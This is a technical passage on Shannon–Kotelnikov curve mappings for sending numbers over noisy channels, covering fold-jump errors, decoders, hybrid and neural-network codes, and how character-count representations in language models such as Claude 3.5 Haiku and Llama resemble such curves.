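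Nearest-point decoding has to pick one of the two tied values. It is right half the time and wrong by 0.0991 otherwise, so its mean squared error is 0.0049. Averaging the two values gives an error of about 0.05 every time, so its mean squared error is 0.0025. For a compass bearing, nearest-point decoding would be wrong by about 36 degrees half the time, and averaging would be wrong by about 18 degrees every time.

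The two receivers give nearly the same estimate when the received point is even a short distance from the midline. If the farther fold has probability q, the expected jump error is qJ² for nearest-point decoding and q(1 − q)J² for averaging, so averaging reduces this error by only the fraction q. The odds in favour of the nearer fold are exp(Δt/σ²), where t is the received point's distance from the midline. For t = 0.05, the odds are about 9 to 1 at σ = 0.1 and 6,000 to 1 at σ = 0.05.

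Over all received points at σ = 0.1, averaging cuts the jump error by 24% and the total error from 296 to about 225 millionths. The folded curve is then more accurate than the plain circle again, because averaging cannot reduce the circle's error of 253 millionths. At σ = 0.05 the reduction in jump error is 22%, and it approaches 1 − π/4, or 21%, as the noise weakens further, so averaging hardly moves the threshold.

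Averaging gains more over nearest-point decoding when the noise is so strong that many folds are plausible, because the average then moves towards the middle of the range. Abou Saleh (2011), in *Source-Channel Mappings with Applications to Compressed Sensing*, compared receivers for a Gaussian number sent over the two-coordinate spiral, including maximum a posteriori (MAP) decoding, which picks the most probable value of x. At low SNR, both MAP decoding and averaging improved substantially on nearest-point decoding, and the spiral then performed as well as the best linear system. At high SNR, averaging had no advantage over nearest-point decoding, and Khina and colleagues also found the two similar at moderate and high SNR. For most noise levels, adjusting the fold spacing to suit the receiver gained only about 0.3 decibels, so a designer can usually keep the spacing calculated for nearest-point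 decoding.

Averaging takes more computation. Abou Saleh replaced the integral with a sum over a fine grid of x values, then stored the answer for each small cell of the received plane in a table. The size of such a table grows exponentially with the number of coordinates. In *Low-Complexity Near-Optimal Decoding for Analog Joint Source Channel Coding Using Space-Filling Curves*, Fresnedo, Vazquez-Araujo and colleagues (2013) proposed a two-step decoder that comes close to the posterior mean with less computation.

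Buvarp and colleagues reported that their neural-network decoder beat both the nearest-point and the minimum-mean-squared-error decoders at low SNR. No decoder can achieve a lower mean squared error than the exact posterior mean, so their minimum-mean-squared-error decoder presumably only approximated it.

The better receiver depends on how the estimate will be used. The posterior mean is the natural choice if a user will average thousands of readings, but MAP decoding is safer if a single reading has to be usable, because its estimate stays on a fold. A receiver can also report both candidates with their probabilities, which is more informative than any single number in the midway case.

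### Prior knowledge and second readings

Prior knowledge of x can help the receiver choose between folds. Suppose recent temperatures make x = 0 nine times as likely as x = 0.0991. A MAP receiver then moves the boundary between the two folds a distance σ² ln 9/Δ towards the less likely one. At σ = 0.1 the boundary moves by 0.05, and the overall rate of mistakes between these folds falls from 1.5% to 0.8%. But when x is 0.0991, the chance of mistaking it for 0 rises from 1.5% to 4.7%. At σ = 0.05 the boundary moves by only 0.013 because, with less noise, the received point is much stronger evidence.

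A second, coarser reading is more useful because it carries information about the present value. Suppose a cheap thermometer measures the same x with a typical error of 0.02, which is about nine times the folded curve's weak-noise error at σ = 0.1 but only a fifth of the difference between neighbouring folds. If the received point is midway between the folds at 0 and 0.0991 and the thermometer shows 0.01, the odds change from even to about 18,000 to 1 in favour of 0. The posterior mean moves to within 0.0002 of that fold.

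Mathematically, the second reading acts as one more coordinate of the curve. Squared separations add once each is measured in units of its own noise, so the distance between neighbouring folds rises from 4.35 to

√((0.435/0.1)² + (0.0991/0.02)²) ≈ 6.6.

The jump rate falls from 1 in 34 to about 1 in 1,000. Separate attention heads, the parts of a language model that gather information from earlier text, could supply complementary readings in the same way.

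A single folded coordinate leaves the input ambiguous. *Ambiguous signals and efficient codes* (2025) measures this ambiguity in bits for responses such as those of genes to a chemical signal. A response that rises and then falls symmetrically over the range leaves two possible inputs, or one bit of ambiguity, and folding it again leaves two bits. Other responses have to supply the missing bits, and a mixture of folded and unfolded responses is more efficient than unfolded ones alone. When each response has more folds than the last, each carries roughly one binary digit of the input. The slow and fast hands in the running example divide the information about the input similarly.

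*Bandwidth-Reduction Analog Mappings for AWGN Channels with Side Information*, published by Alustiza, Erdozain and colleagues in 2012, described a way to compress two source numbers into one channel coordinate for a receiver that already has a noisy copy of both. The method divides the plane of source pairs into hexagons. The receiver uses its noisy copy to find the hexagon and the channel coordinate to find the position inside it, although the final estimate combines all the evidence by averaging. The best hexagon size grew almost in proportion to the noise in the copy.

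### Less noise than expected, or more

A transmitter often has to fix its curve without knowing σ. The next table compares the running example, designed for σ = 0.05, with curves from the same family redesigned for each noise level. The last column shows a simple digital system that rounds x to two decimal digits and sends each digit as one of ten positions on a clock dial. All three use four coordinates and a total energy of 1. The table gives mean squared errors in millionths for a compass bearing, with nearest-point decoding.

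| σ | SNR (dB) | Fixed curve, a = 10 | Redesigned curve | Digital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14 | 296 | 21 (a = 5) | 323 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 1.39 | 1.39 (a = 10) | 8.5 |
| 0.025 | 26 | 0.31 | 0.097 (a = 19) | 8.3 |
| 0.0125 | 32 | 0.078 | 0.0067 (a = 36) | 8.3 |

With less noise than expected, the fixed curve keeps improving, but by the last row its error is 12 times that of the redesigned curve. The digital system's error levels off at 8.3 millionths, which engineers call the levelling-off effect, because even a perfect channel cannot restore the digits that rounding removed. With more noise than expected, the fixed curve and the digital system fail at about the same noise level, because the digital system's dial positions are almost exactly as far apart as the curve's folds.

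Long error-correcting codes would make a digital system far more accurate at the noise level it was built for. But as Khina and colleagues point out, the system would still fail when the SNR is below its design value and gain nothing when the SNR is above it.

Abou Saleh tested spirals designed for SNRs of 6 and 16 decibels at other SNRs, with a receiver that knew the true noise level. Above the design SNR, the spirals gained one decibel of accuracy per decibel of SNR, like any fixed curve. Below it, accuracy dropped sharply with nearest-point decoding, less sharply with MAP decoding, and least with averaging. Strong noise reduced accuracy much more for the 16-decibel spiral than for the 6-decibel one.

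The receiver can estimate σ from the points it receives. When the noise is weak, the average squared distance from a received point to the curve is (N − 1)σ², since noise along the curve does not change that distance. In the running example, an average of 0.0075 implies σ = 0.05. The transmitter cannot use this estimate unless the receiver sends it back, and a transmitter broadcasting to many receivers has no single noise level to design for.

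One remedy is to choose the curve with the smallest average error over the noise levels that may occur. Suppose σ is equally likely to be 0.04 or 0.08. The curve with a = 10 has errors of 0.80 and 67.5 millionths, an average of 34 millionths. With a = 7, the errors are 1.6 and 9.3 millionths, and their average of 5.5 millionths is the lowest for any whole-number a. The best choice for σ = 0.08 alone is a = 6, so the stronger noise largely determines the choice of a even though it occurs only half the time.

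### Hybrid digital–analog schemes

A hybrid scheme rounds the number, as a digital system does, but also sends the rounding error. The following version uses two coordinates and a total energy of 1, and is designed for noise of σ = 0.05. The source is uniform from 0 to 1.

1. Quantise. Divide the range into six cells of width 1/6 and find the midpoint of the cell that contains x. For x = 0.637 this is the fourth cell, with midpoint 0.5833.
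2. Send the coarse part robustly. Give the cells the levels −1, −0.6, −0.2, 0.2, 0.6 and 1 on the first coordinate. The fourth cell has level 0.2.
3. Send the remainder as an amplitude. The remainder is 0.637 − 0.5833 = 0.0537. Multiplying it by 15.18, which uses up the remaining energy, gives 0.815 on the second coordinate.
4. Decode. If the channel adds −0.07 and 0.04, the receiver gets (0.13, 0.855). The nearest level is 0.2, and 0.855/15.18 is 0.0563, so the estimate is 0.5833 + 0.0563 = 0.6396.

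The error is 0.0026. If the noise on the first coordinate had been −0.21, the receiver would have chosen the level −0.2 and returned 0.473, an error of 0.164. This happens about once in 19,000 transmissions at the design noise level.

The total mean squared error is about 12 millionths. Without the remainder, it would be at least 2,300 millionths, however weak the noise. Halving the noise reduces the error to 2.7 millionths, because the remainder is not rounded and its error keeps falling as the noise weakens. Doubling the noise raises the total error to about 1,100 millionths, so the hybrid still has a threshold.

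In the plane, this code is six parallel lines, much like Shannon's winding line without the connecting links. Its error is slightly below the spiral's, which was about 14 millionths at the same energy and noise. Khina and colleagues, who used the spiral, acknowledge that some hybrids outperform it.

Hybrid codes and curve mappings are closely related. Taherzadeh and Khandani show that the signals of the simplest chaotic code form parallel segments in a cube. If we rotate the segments to line up with one axis and trim the ends to fit a cube again, we get a hybrid code with almost the same performance.

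Abou Saleh extended the idea to three coordinates by sending the value, rounded to one of 35 levels, on one coordinate and the remainder along a spiral in the other two. The receiver decoded the two parts separately, which is simpler than computing the ideal joint average. At every SNR tested, this scheme was more accurate than a hybrid that sent the remainder linearly, though the two were close at low SNR.

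In the robustness test, Abou Saleh fixed each transmitter for an SNR of 10, 18 or 22 decibels and varied the noise, again giving the receiver the true noise level. Both hybrids tolerated some mismatch, and the spiral version's lead grew with SNR. Sending the remainder along a spiral adds a second threshold to the one for the rounded value.

Hybrids that encode long blocks can reach the theoretical limit at their design SNR and still improve above it. But Taherzadeh and Khandani prove that for any family of hybrids with limited delay, the gap to the limit in decibels grows without bound as the SNR rises, even if a different member is used for each noise level.

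### Codes learned by neural networks

Instead of choosing a curve, a designer can train one neural network as the transmitter and another as the receiver, with simulated noise between them. Xuan and Narayanan did this for a Gaussian number sent over two coordinates in *Analog Joint Source-Channel Coding for Gaussian Sources over AWGN Channels* (2020). They trained the networks to minimise the mean squared error under a power limit and gave them no information about spirals or other known curves.

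The trained code outperformed an Archimedean spiral at SNRs from 0 to 25 decibels and matched it at 30, but the spiral may not be the right baseline. Another hand-designed curve, developed with an averaging receiver, did about as well as the network at low and medium SNR, and the network stayed within 2 decibels of it at high SNR. A network trained on squared error learns to approximate the posterior mean, so much of its lead over the spiral may come from the receiver.

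After training at 30 decibels, the learned transmitter traced a folded, space-filling curve that was not a spiral, which suggests that quite different shapes can perform almost equally well. When Xuan and Narayanan sent two numbers over four coordinates, two of the coordinates depended mainly on one number and two on the other. Each coordinate rose and fell in nearly straight pieces as its number increased. The network had learned a separate folded code for each number and did little to encode them jointly.

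They did not report the SNR at which folding begins. Numerically optimised quantisers for the reverse problem, in which two numbers share one coordinate, give a rough indication. Abou Saleh shows one whose points form a straight line at 0 decibels and a double spiral at 20. For one uniform number sent over two coordinates, we can estimate from the error formulas that the simplest hybrid, which has two parallel segments, becomes better than a straight line at an SNR of about 6 decibels. A gently bent curve might beat the line at a lower SNR.

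A code trained at one SNR has the same mismatch problem as a hand-designed curve when the actual SNR differs. Xuan and Narayanan tested their trained code at other SNRs and found that it outperformed the spiral over almost the whole range and that its performance declined gradually at low SNR.

Most recent work on learned codes concerns images, where Gündüz, Wigger and colleagues credit deep learning with reviving the field (*Joint Source-Channel Coding*, 2024). Storing a separate network for every noise level takes too much memory, so *DeepJSCC-l++* (2023) trains one pair of networks and gives the transmitter the SNR as an input. That works only if the transmitter knows the SNR. *Topology-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding for Semantic Communication* (2026) instead draws the SNR at random from five values between 0 and 20 dB during training, which amounts to minimising the average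 error over those noise levels.

A trained receiver can also repeatedly adjust the received signal towards a more probable one before decoding it. Lee, Hu and Kim (2023) used this method in *Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with Iterative Source Error Correction*. When the noise differed from the noise used in training, it produced more reliable images than a single pass did.

The most recent work on sending single numbers combines hand-designed curves with learned receivers. In November 2026, Buvarp and Werner used neural networks to decode their multi-curve code. At an SNR of 10 decibels in four dimensions, the network that identifies the curve was correct 74% of the time with two curves and 54% with three. In six dimensions, its accuracy with two curves was 83%.

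They report that the codes with several curves were nevertheless more accurate than a single curve at that SNR, which is hard to reconcile with the error rates. Their two four-dimensional curves differ only in the lengths of the hands, so a receiver that picks the wrong curve finds nearly the right position on it and misreads x by about half its range. If that happens 26% of the time, the mean squared error is about 0.065, whereas the weak-noise formula gives about 0.0003 for the single curve.

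## How far a language model's character count resembles a curve mapping

A language model that continues text wrapped at a fixed width has to track the number of characters in the current line. In several models this count corresponds to a position on a curve in a few dimensions, and in at least one of them the curve twists much as a Shannon–Kotelnikov mapping does. The geometry is a good match, but the noise and the decoder are quite different, and the curve hardly folds in the open models that researchers have examined.

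### Reading a number inside a model

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Each token arrives as an arbitrary code number, so nothing in the input shows how many characters the token contains. For every token, the model computes a list of numbers called the activation vector, which has 4,096 entries in Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B. Each of the model's stacked layers adds its output to the vector, and researchers call this running total the residual stream.

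Attention heads supply some of these additions. A head compares the current token's vector with those of earlier tokens by taking inner products. The softmax function turns the results into positive weights that add up to 1. The head then copies information from the earlier tokens in proportion to these weights.

Researchers use probes and principal components to find a count in these vectors. A probe is a simple formula that researchers fit to activation vectors to recover a known quantity. The model does not use it. Principal components are perpendicular directions, chosen so that the first captures as much of the variation among the vectors as possible, the second captures as much as possible of what remains, and so on. If a few components capture nearly all the variation, the vectors lie close to a space of a few dimensions.

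### The count curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) report the most detailed measurements in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They removed the line breaks from passages of prose and rewrapped the text at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model usually predicted the breaks in the right places. In one example, the limit is 50 characters, the line already has 42, and the next word is "aluminum". With its space and full stop, the word needs ten more characters, so the right prediction is a line break.

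For each character count from 1 to 150, the researchers averaged the activation vectors at layer 2. Six principal components captured 95% of the variation among these averages. In the first three components the averages form a curve like a helix, and in the next three they form a more complicated twist. The model's predictions depend on this six-dimensional space. When the researchers took the vector for 42 characters and replaced the part in this space with the average for another count, the probability of a line break changed accordingly.

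They also broke the activation vectors down into a large dictionary of "features", directions that are each active on only some tokens. Ten features follow the character count. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. For most counts, two features are active at once. The ranges widen as the count rises.

After layer 1, probes trained to identify the character count had a root-mean-square error of 5 characters. Each probe responds most strongly at its own count. The response drops at counts further away, then partly recovers at counts further still. This pattern is called ringing, an alternation of negative and positive similarity between the vectors for distant counts. The central peak narrows and the ringing strengthens from layer 0 to layer 3.

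Gurnee and colleagues explain the extra dimensions by the need to tell neighbouring counts apart. If the model stored the count along a single ray, neighbouring counts would have to be spaced widely enough to stand out from the noise, so the vector for 150 would be far longer than the vector for 1. Models also rescale vectors before using them, which makes this worse because rescaling keeps only a vector's direction, and the directions of points on a line span at most half a turn. A curve in several dimensions can keep neighbours apart while all its points stay at a similar distance from the origin. The power limit in a Shannon–Kotelnikov mapping forces a long curve to bend for the same reason.

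The paper's explanation of ringing starts from an ideal that needs 150 dimensions, in which the vector for each count is similar to those for nearby counts and perpendicular to all the others. For simplicity, the example joins the counts into a ring. It then keeps only the few components that best preserve the similarities between the vectors. The narrow peak in similarity around each count is now built from a few smooth waves, so it undershoots zero and rebounds because it cannot drop to zero and stay there. Cutting off the high frequencies of a sharp pulse produces the same ripples.

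### Matching the parts

If the count curve is a curve mapping, the character count is the source number and the average vectors trace the code. The vector's normalised length corresponds to signal power, the noise comes from other activity and estimation errors, and the later layers act as the decoder.

The character count is a reasonable source, although it takes only whole values. Low counts are much more common than high ones, since every line passes through 10 but only long lines reach 140. By the cube-root rule for speed, the curve should therefore move more slowly at high counts. The features widen at higher counts, which is consistent with a slower curve, but counting errors that build up along the line would also widen them. Gurnee and colleagues report the widening without fitting a law to it.

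The curve and the code have an exact mathematical link. Keeping five components of the ideal ring gives one constant coordinate and two pairs of coordinates that each trace a circle, one going round once while the other goes round twice. Apart from the constant, this curve belongs to the same family that Buvarp and colleagues searched for good codes. If the original peak is very narrow, the two circles have equal radius. The similarity between two counts then falls to −0.25 when they are 44 apart and recovers to 0.2 when they are 75 apart.

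These similarities also give the fold spacing, since two vectors of length r with cosine similarity c are r√(2(1 − c)) apart. A similarity of 0.2 puts the nearest fold of the toy curve 1.26r away, only slightly closer than two perpendicular vectors, which are 1.41r apart. In the four-dimensional running example, neighbouring folds have a similarity of 0.905 and are 0.435r apart. Ringing shows that a curve turns back towards itself, but faint ringing means that its folds are still far apart. The outlying bands in Haiku's probe responses are faint.

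Unlike a code, the model's curve must also allow a linear operation that slides the whole curve along itself. Certain attention heads use this operation to find out how near the end of the line is. They compare the character count with the line width by turning one curve until it lines up with the other at a small offset. Clock curves allow this because adding d to x turns each hand through a fixed angle. The Archimedean spiral and Shannon's winding line do not, however well they perform as codes. Gurnee and colleagues point out that most strongly curved loops lack the property too, whereas Haiku's curve has it. A clock-like curve in a model may therefore have that shape because it allows comparison rather than because it protects against noise.

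Power has only a loose counterpart in the model. Rescaling fixes the length of the whole activation vector, and the count takes up only part of that vector. A stronger count signal would leave less room for the vector's other information, but no fixed budget P applies to the six count dimensions. The length of the vector's component in those dimensions may also carry information. Gurnee and colleagues treat it as a measure of confidence in the count. On a clock curve, every transmitted point is the same distance from the origin, so this length can't vary.

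### What plays the part of noise

A radio channel adds new random errors to every transmission, whereas a model that processes the same text twice computes the same vector, apart from rounding. The variation comes from differences in the text. Two lines of 42 characters can contain different words, and other information about those words in the vector can shift it away from the average for 42. These shifts may not be Gaussian, equally strong in every direction, or independent of the count. If any of these conditions fails, the nearest point on the curve may not be the most probable one.

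Estimation errors differ from channel noise because they occur before the encoding. Haiku's attention heads estimate the count roughly by multiplying the number of tokens in the line by an average token length of about four characters, then correcting for long and short tokens. If the result is 45 when the true count is 42, the vector lies near the correct point for 45, and no decoder can remove the error from the vector alone. A longer curve reduces the effect of channel noise but not this error. The probe error of 5 characters combines both kinds of error, so it cannot simply be inserted into the formula σ/v. It could also conceal jumps, since readings that were off by 3 characters 99% of the time and by 40 the other 1% would give the same figure.

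*Same Geometry, Opposite Noise* (Cacioli, 2026) tested whether the spread of a language model's representations of a number depends on the number's size. The study placed 26 written numbers from 1 to 1,000 in the same five sentences and measured how far the five vectors for each number lay from their average. It covered 16 layers in each of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, two versions of Llama and one of Mistral. In animals, the noise in such representations grows in proportion to the number. In all 48 combinations of model and layer, the spread instead fell slightly as the number rose.

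The average exponents ran from −0.031 to −0.046, a fall of about 19 to 27% between 1 and 1,000 (Cacioli puts it at 10 to 15%). The exponents were steeper, from −0.085 to −0.21, along the direction in which the numbers differ most. The overall fall almost disappeared after Cacioli subtracted the average shift that each sentence caused. The spread correlated much more strongly with how often a number occurs in ordinary text (rank correlation of about 0.84), probably because common numbers appear in more varied contexts.

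If the spread over sentences is a fair stand-in for noise, this result breaks two assumptions of the standard channel, because σ depends on both the value sent and the direction. However, five sentences give only a rough estimate of the spread for any one number. The result also concerns numbers that appear in the text, whereas the model has to work out a running character count by adding up token lengths. That count could easily show the opposite pattern, and the widening features in Haiku suggest that it does.

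### What plays the part of the decoder

Gurnee and colleagues describe the model's estimate of the count as the nearest point on the curve, which is the nearest-point rule. But this is their way of summarising the vector, and they did not observe any later layer searching for the nearest point.

Attention heads are closer to the averaging receiver. If all points on a curve have the same length, the noise is Gaussian, and all values were equally likely beforehand, the probability of each value is proportional to exp(y · s(x)/σ²). A softmax of scaled inner products has the same form. Ringing does little damage because the softmax gives much more weight to larger inner products. When they are scaled up by a factor of 10, a similarity of 1 gets about 3,000 times the weight of a similarity of 0.2. But an attention head assigns its weights to earlier tokens in the text rather than to the 150 possible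 counts, and it passes on information copied from those tokens rather than an estimate of x.

The model also differs in purpose, since it is trained to predict the next token rather than to minimize squared error in the count. On a line of 150 characters, mistaking a count of 30 for 70 may not worsen the prediction, while an error of three characters near the margin can put the line break in the wrong place.

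One measurement is evidence against frequent fold jumps in Haiku. A linear formula fitted to the residual stream after layer 1 accounts for 98.5% of the variance in the character count. For counts spread evenly from 1 to 150, that leaves a typical error of about 5 characters, no worse than that of the 150 separate probes. The count therefore rises almost steadily along a single direction. Two counts 50 apart are separated by nearly ten typical errors in that direction, and Gaussian noise would push a reading past the midpoint less than once in 500,000 readings. This direction works like the cheap second thermometer that separated the folds in the running example. Jumps could still be common if the errors have a long tail, or if the later layers don't use this direction and rely only on the parts of the curve that turn back.

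### Capacity, optimality and space-filling curves

Gurnee and colleagues describe the count curve as an optimal tradeoff between capacity and resolution, with deep connections to space-filling curves. Of these terms, resolution has a direct equivalent in curve mappings. The distance between neighbouring counts, relative to the noise, is the speed of the curve divided by σ.

They use "capacity" as an analogy, to mean roughly the number of dimensions. Shannon's capacity also depends on the SNR and is measured in bits. For a count spread evenly over 150 values, the information limit allows an error of 5 characters over six Gaussian coordinates at an SNR of only about 0.9, just below 0 decibels. Whether Haiku comes close to this limit depends on the SNR in its six count dimensions, which can't be determined from the probe error alone.

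"Optimal" also has a different meaning here, which is that the truncated ring gives the best low-dimensional copy of a chosen table of similarities. Ringing also appears in a second model, in which Gurnee and colleagues simulated 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions. Each point attracts its six nearest neighbours on either side and repels all the others. They chose the number six to match the probe error, so they set the noise level by hand. A code designer would want neighbours to repel each other, because attraction shortens the curve. Neither calculation minimises the error in the count under a limit on power.

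The link to space-filling curves holds only in a limit. As the number of points in the simulation grows and the attraction reaches over a smaller share of them, the curve folds more tightly and approaches one that fills the sphere. The model's curve is far from this limit because it represents only 150 counts, which the model can distinguish only to within about 5.

### The same count in open models

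Anthropic does not publish Haiku's weights, so outsiders cannot repeat the measurements. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) applied similar methods to open models, using text wrapped at 150 characters. The table gives the layer where a linear probe predicted the count best and the typical error its fit implies if counts are evenly spread. It also gives the share of variation among the average vectors that three principal components capture.

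| Model | Best layer | Typical probe error (characters) | Share in three components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 11 | 16 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 17 | 95.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 20 | 97.1% |
| Pythia-160m | 3 | 22 | 95.4% |
| Pythia-410m | 6 | 23 | 97.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 18 | 31 | 98.2% |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 35 | 78.8% |

Most of these models have a smooth, ordered count curve, but it differs from Haiku's. The count is never easiest to read in the first two layers, and three components are usually enough, whereas Haiku needed six. In Llama, Qwen and Gemma-2, the curve completes about one turn over 155 characters. That is almost exactly the width of the wrapped lines, so the period may reflect the range of counts in the test as much as the models themselves.

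Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, found the same helix in Llama-3.1-8B, with a better probe whose typical error works out to about 14 characters. Over counts from 20 to 150, an ideal one-turn helix accounts for 69% of the variation among individual tokens in the three dimensions they examined. When they extended the range to 300 characters, the share dropped to 18%, because the curve does not make a second turn in those dimensions. Between 20 and 150 characters, the curve therefore has no second fold that noise could push an estimate onto, except perhaps where its two ends approach each other.

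If we count the remaining 31% as noise, the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is about 2.2, or 3.5 decibels. Well-designed codes also bend very little at an SNR this low, while Haiku, whose count is much easier to read, has the more twisted curve. This fits the theory, but the evidence is weak because the comparison involves different texts and layers, and some of the 31% must come from the helix being the wrong shape.

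Another possible explanation is that these are all curves of averages, and averaging blurs tight turns. If a model's estimate of the count has a Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 14 characters, the average vector for a true count of 42 mixes points from a wide stretch of the curve. Over a range of 150 characters, a hand that goes round three times would shrink to 21% of its real length in the averages, while a hand that goes round once would keep 84%. With an error of 5 characters, the three-turn hand would keep 82%. Llama's individual vectors might therefore follow a more folded curve than the averages show. Blurring could also account for some of the sharpening in Haiku, where ringing would grow from layer to layer because the estimates improve.

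Llama uses the space in which the curve lies. When Todd and colleagues removed the three main components at a line width of 150, the average error in the position of line breaks rose from 7.6 to 22.5 characters, whereas removing three random directions made no difference. They also trained the model to bring its vectors closer to an ideal helix, without training it on line breaks, and the average error over all widths fell from 13.5 to 7.3 characters. But when they copied only the improved helix coordinates into the original model, the error fell only to 12.9. The later layers evidently use more than the helix, which makes it hard to treat them as a decoder for that curve.

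In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) studied character counts in Gemma 3 4B, using passages of *Pride and Prejudice* wrapped at widths from 30 to 80 characters. In the early layers, the average vectors lie along a line whose far end is squashed together. A smooth spiral appears only at layers 18 to 22 of 34. (At layer 26, the curve gains extra grooves according to the paper's text, but dissipates according to the figure's caption.) Removing the count directions does more harm in layers 0 to 5, before the spiral appears, than in the layers where the curve is clearest. They also found that seven of the eight cleanest count features at layer 20 each follow a single neuron, so individual neurons can produce the overlapping ranges that Gurnee and colleagues found with a learned dictionary.

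Other ordered quantities give mixed results. Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, examined bracket depth, code indentation, position in a table and the size of written numbers in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B. For bracket depth and table columns, one principal component captures more than 90% of the variation among the averages. A curve with nearly all its variation in one direction is almost straight and makes little use of extra dimensions, though Bassi and Tomar regard the result as a replication of Haiku's curve. For bracket depth in Gemma-2-2B, the averages barely form a curve, because depth 0 is separate from the rest and depths 2 to 10 are nearly identical.

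Indentation takes two or three components, while number size takes four or five and has no clear order. The attention heads of Qwen3-4B rearrange both quantities far more than those of the Gemma models do, but they preserve the order only for indentation. Bassi and Tomar also warn that averages can form a neat curve even when individual tokens do not lie near it. Swapping the main directions between tokens ruined the probes' accuracy, which shows where the information is stored, but Bassi and Tomar did not test whether the swap changed what the models wrote.

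Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a much larger model, is a closer match to Haiku. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) found that it compares its current position with a target length when, for example, it writes a sentence with a set number of words. They describe the geometry as identical to that in the earlier finding. Two of the three also worked on the Haiku study, so this is not a fully independent confirmation.

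Chaudhari's *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* tracks how a count curve forms in a small model trained to break synthetic text at a fixed width. The curve emerged during a sudden phase change in training, at about the time the model began to predict line breaks accurately. Removing the count directions had no effect early in training, but it did more and more harm as the curve approached its final shape. This change comes from training rather than a rise in noise, so it is not the threshold effect. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a sudden improvement in performance can come from the combined contributions of many attention heads that each develop gradually.

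## How to tell whether a model misreads a count by jumping folds

A model that breaks a line in the wrong place may have miscounted for any of several reasons. We can identify the reason by examining many errors together rather than a single one, especially if we also know where the activation vector lay when each count went wrong.

### Three patterns of error

Suppose the true count is 90 and the nearest folds of the count curve represent counts 40 higher and 40 lower. Weak noise scatters the readings around 90, with fewer readings further out. Fold jumps add small clusters near 50 and 130, with hardly any readings near 70 or 110. The shape of the curve sets the distance of 40, so more noise puts more readings into the outer clusters without moving them.

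A faulty input is an error made before the count reaches the curve. If the model starts counting 12 characters late, it reads 78 instead of 90. At the next word, six characters later, it reads 84 instead of 96. The count rises at the right rate but stays 12 too low until the line ends.

Two peaks in a histogram do not prove that folds are responsible, because the same faulty input recurring on many lines also produces a second cluster. The vector's position helps distinguish the two causes. Large Gaussian errors are much rarer than small ones, so most errors that push a vector past the midpoint between two folds push it only slightly past. A vector that has jumped therefore tends to lie roughly midway between the folds, far from both. After a faulty input, the vector lies close to the point on the curve for the wrong count.

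This check must be done at the layer where the error first appears. Gurnee and colleagues found that attention heads in layer 1 of Claude 3.5 Haiku use the rough count from layer 0 to compute a better one. If a jump made the rough count wrong, layer 1 could write a new vector close to the curve but on the wrong fold, and the jump would look like a faulty input there.

### Why ringing alone does not show danger

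Vectors of length 1 with similarity r are √(2(1 − r)) apart, so the folds in the toy ring of 150 counts, which have a similarity of 0.2, are 1.26 apart. How often a reading jumps between them depends on the noise. Each character moves the point 0.059 along the toy curve, and neighbouring folds represent counts 75 apart. With noise of σ = 0.15, the typical weak-noise error is 2.5 characters, and the jump formula gives about one jump in 80,000 readings. With σ = 0.22, the typical weak-noise error is 3.7 characters, and the rate is about one in 500. The average vectors, and therefore the ringing, are the same at both noise levels.

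The overall error of a probe limits the jump rate from another direction. Haiku's probes had a root-mean-square error of 5 characters, which is a mean squared error of 25. If a fraction p of the readings are wrong by at least D characters, those readings alone contribute at least pD² to the mean squared error. Therefore

p ≤ (5/D)².

The limit is 0.44% for D = 75, 1.6% for D = 40 and 17% for D = 12, so the bound constrains short jumps only weakly.

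Jumps can matter even when their rate is below the bound. On the toy ring at σ = 0.22, weak noise contributes about 14 to the mean squared error and jumps contribute about 11, for a total of 25. A probe would have a root-mean-square error of 5 characters, and nearly half of the mean squared error would come from one reading in 500. The bound is also an average over all tokens, so jumps could be more common at some counts. If counts above 120 made up a twentieth of the tokens and every jump happened there, as many as 9% of those readings could be jumps of 75 characters.

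### A test in five steps

The theory makes predictions that a researcher with access to a model's activations could check in this order.

1. Measure the distance between the average vectors for every pair of counts. Plotted against the difference in count, the distance first rises, and any later dip marks a fold. The bottom of the dip gives the fold spacing Δ, and its position gives the size of the jump, D.
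2. Estimate the noise covariance. Subtract from each activation vector the average for its count, and record how much the remainders vary in each direction and how far they vary together. In a six-dimensional count space this takes 21 numbers.
3. Predict the confusion matrix, a table showing how often the receiver reads each true count as each possible count. To fill it in, add random noise with the measured covariance to each average vector and find the nearest point on the curve. Fold jumps produce stripes parallel to the diagonal, at a distance D from it.
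4. Compare the prediction with the probes' actual errors, and then with the model's newline errors, on text that played no part in the first three steps.
5. Add noise to the count directions and increase it gradually. See whether a second cluster of errors appears at D, and whether it grows as the jump formula predicts.

The distances in the first step have to be measured separately for each attention head that uses the count, because two folds may lie far apart in the full activation space but close together in the few directions that a head reads.

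In the second step, using a single value of σ can give a very inaccurate jump rate, because the noise may be larger in some directions than in others. If u is the unit vector from one fold to its neighbour and Σ is the covariance matrix, the noise in that direction has standard deviation √(uᵀΣu), which should replace σ in the jump formula. On the toy ring, doubling the noise in that one direction from 0.15 to 0.30 raises the jump rate from one in 80,000 to one in 57. Cacioli's results for written numbers suggest that such differences between directions are likely. For a running count, the measured spread also includes errors in adding up token lengths, which move the vector along the curve. These errors need to be estimated separately from the noise that causes jumps, which pushes the vector off the curve.

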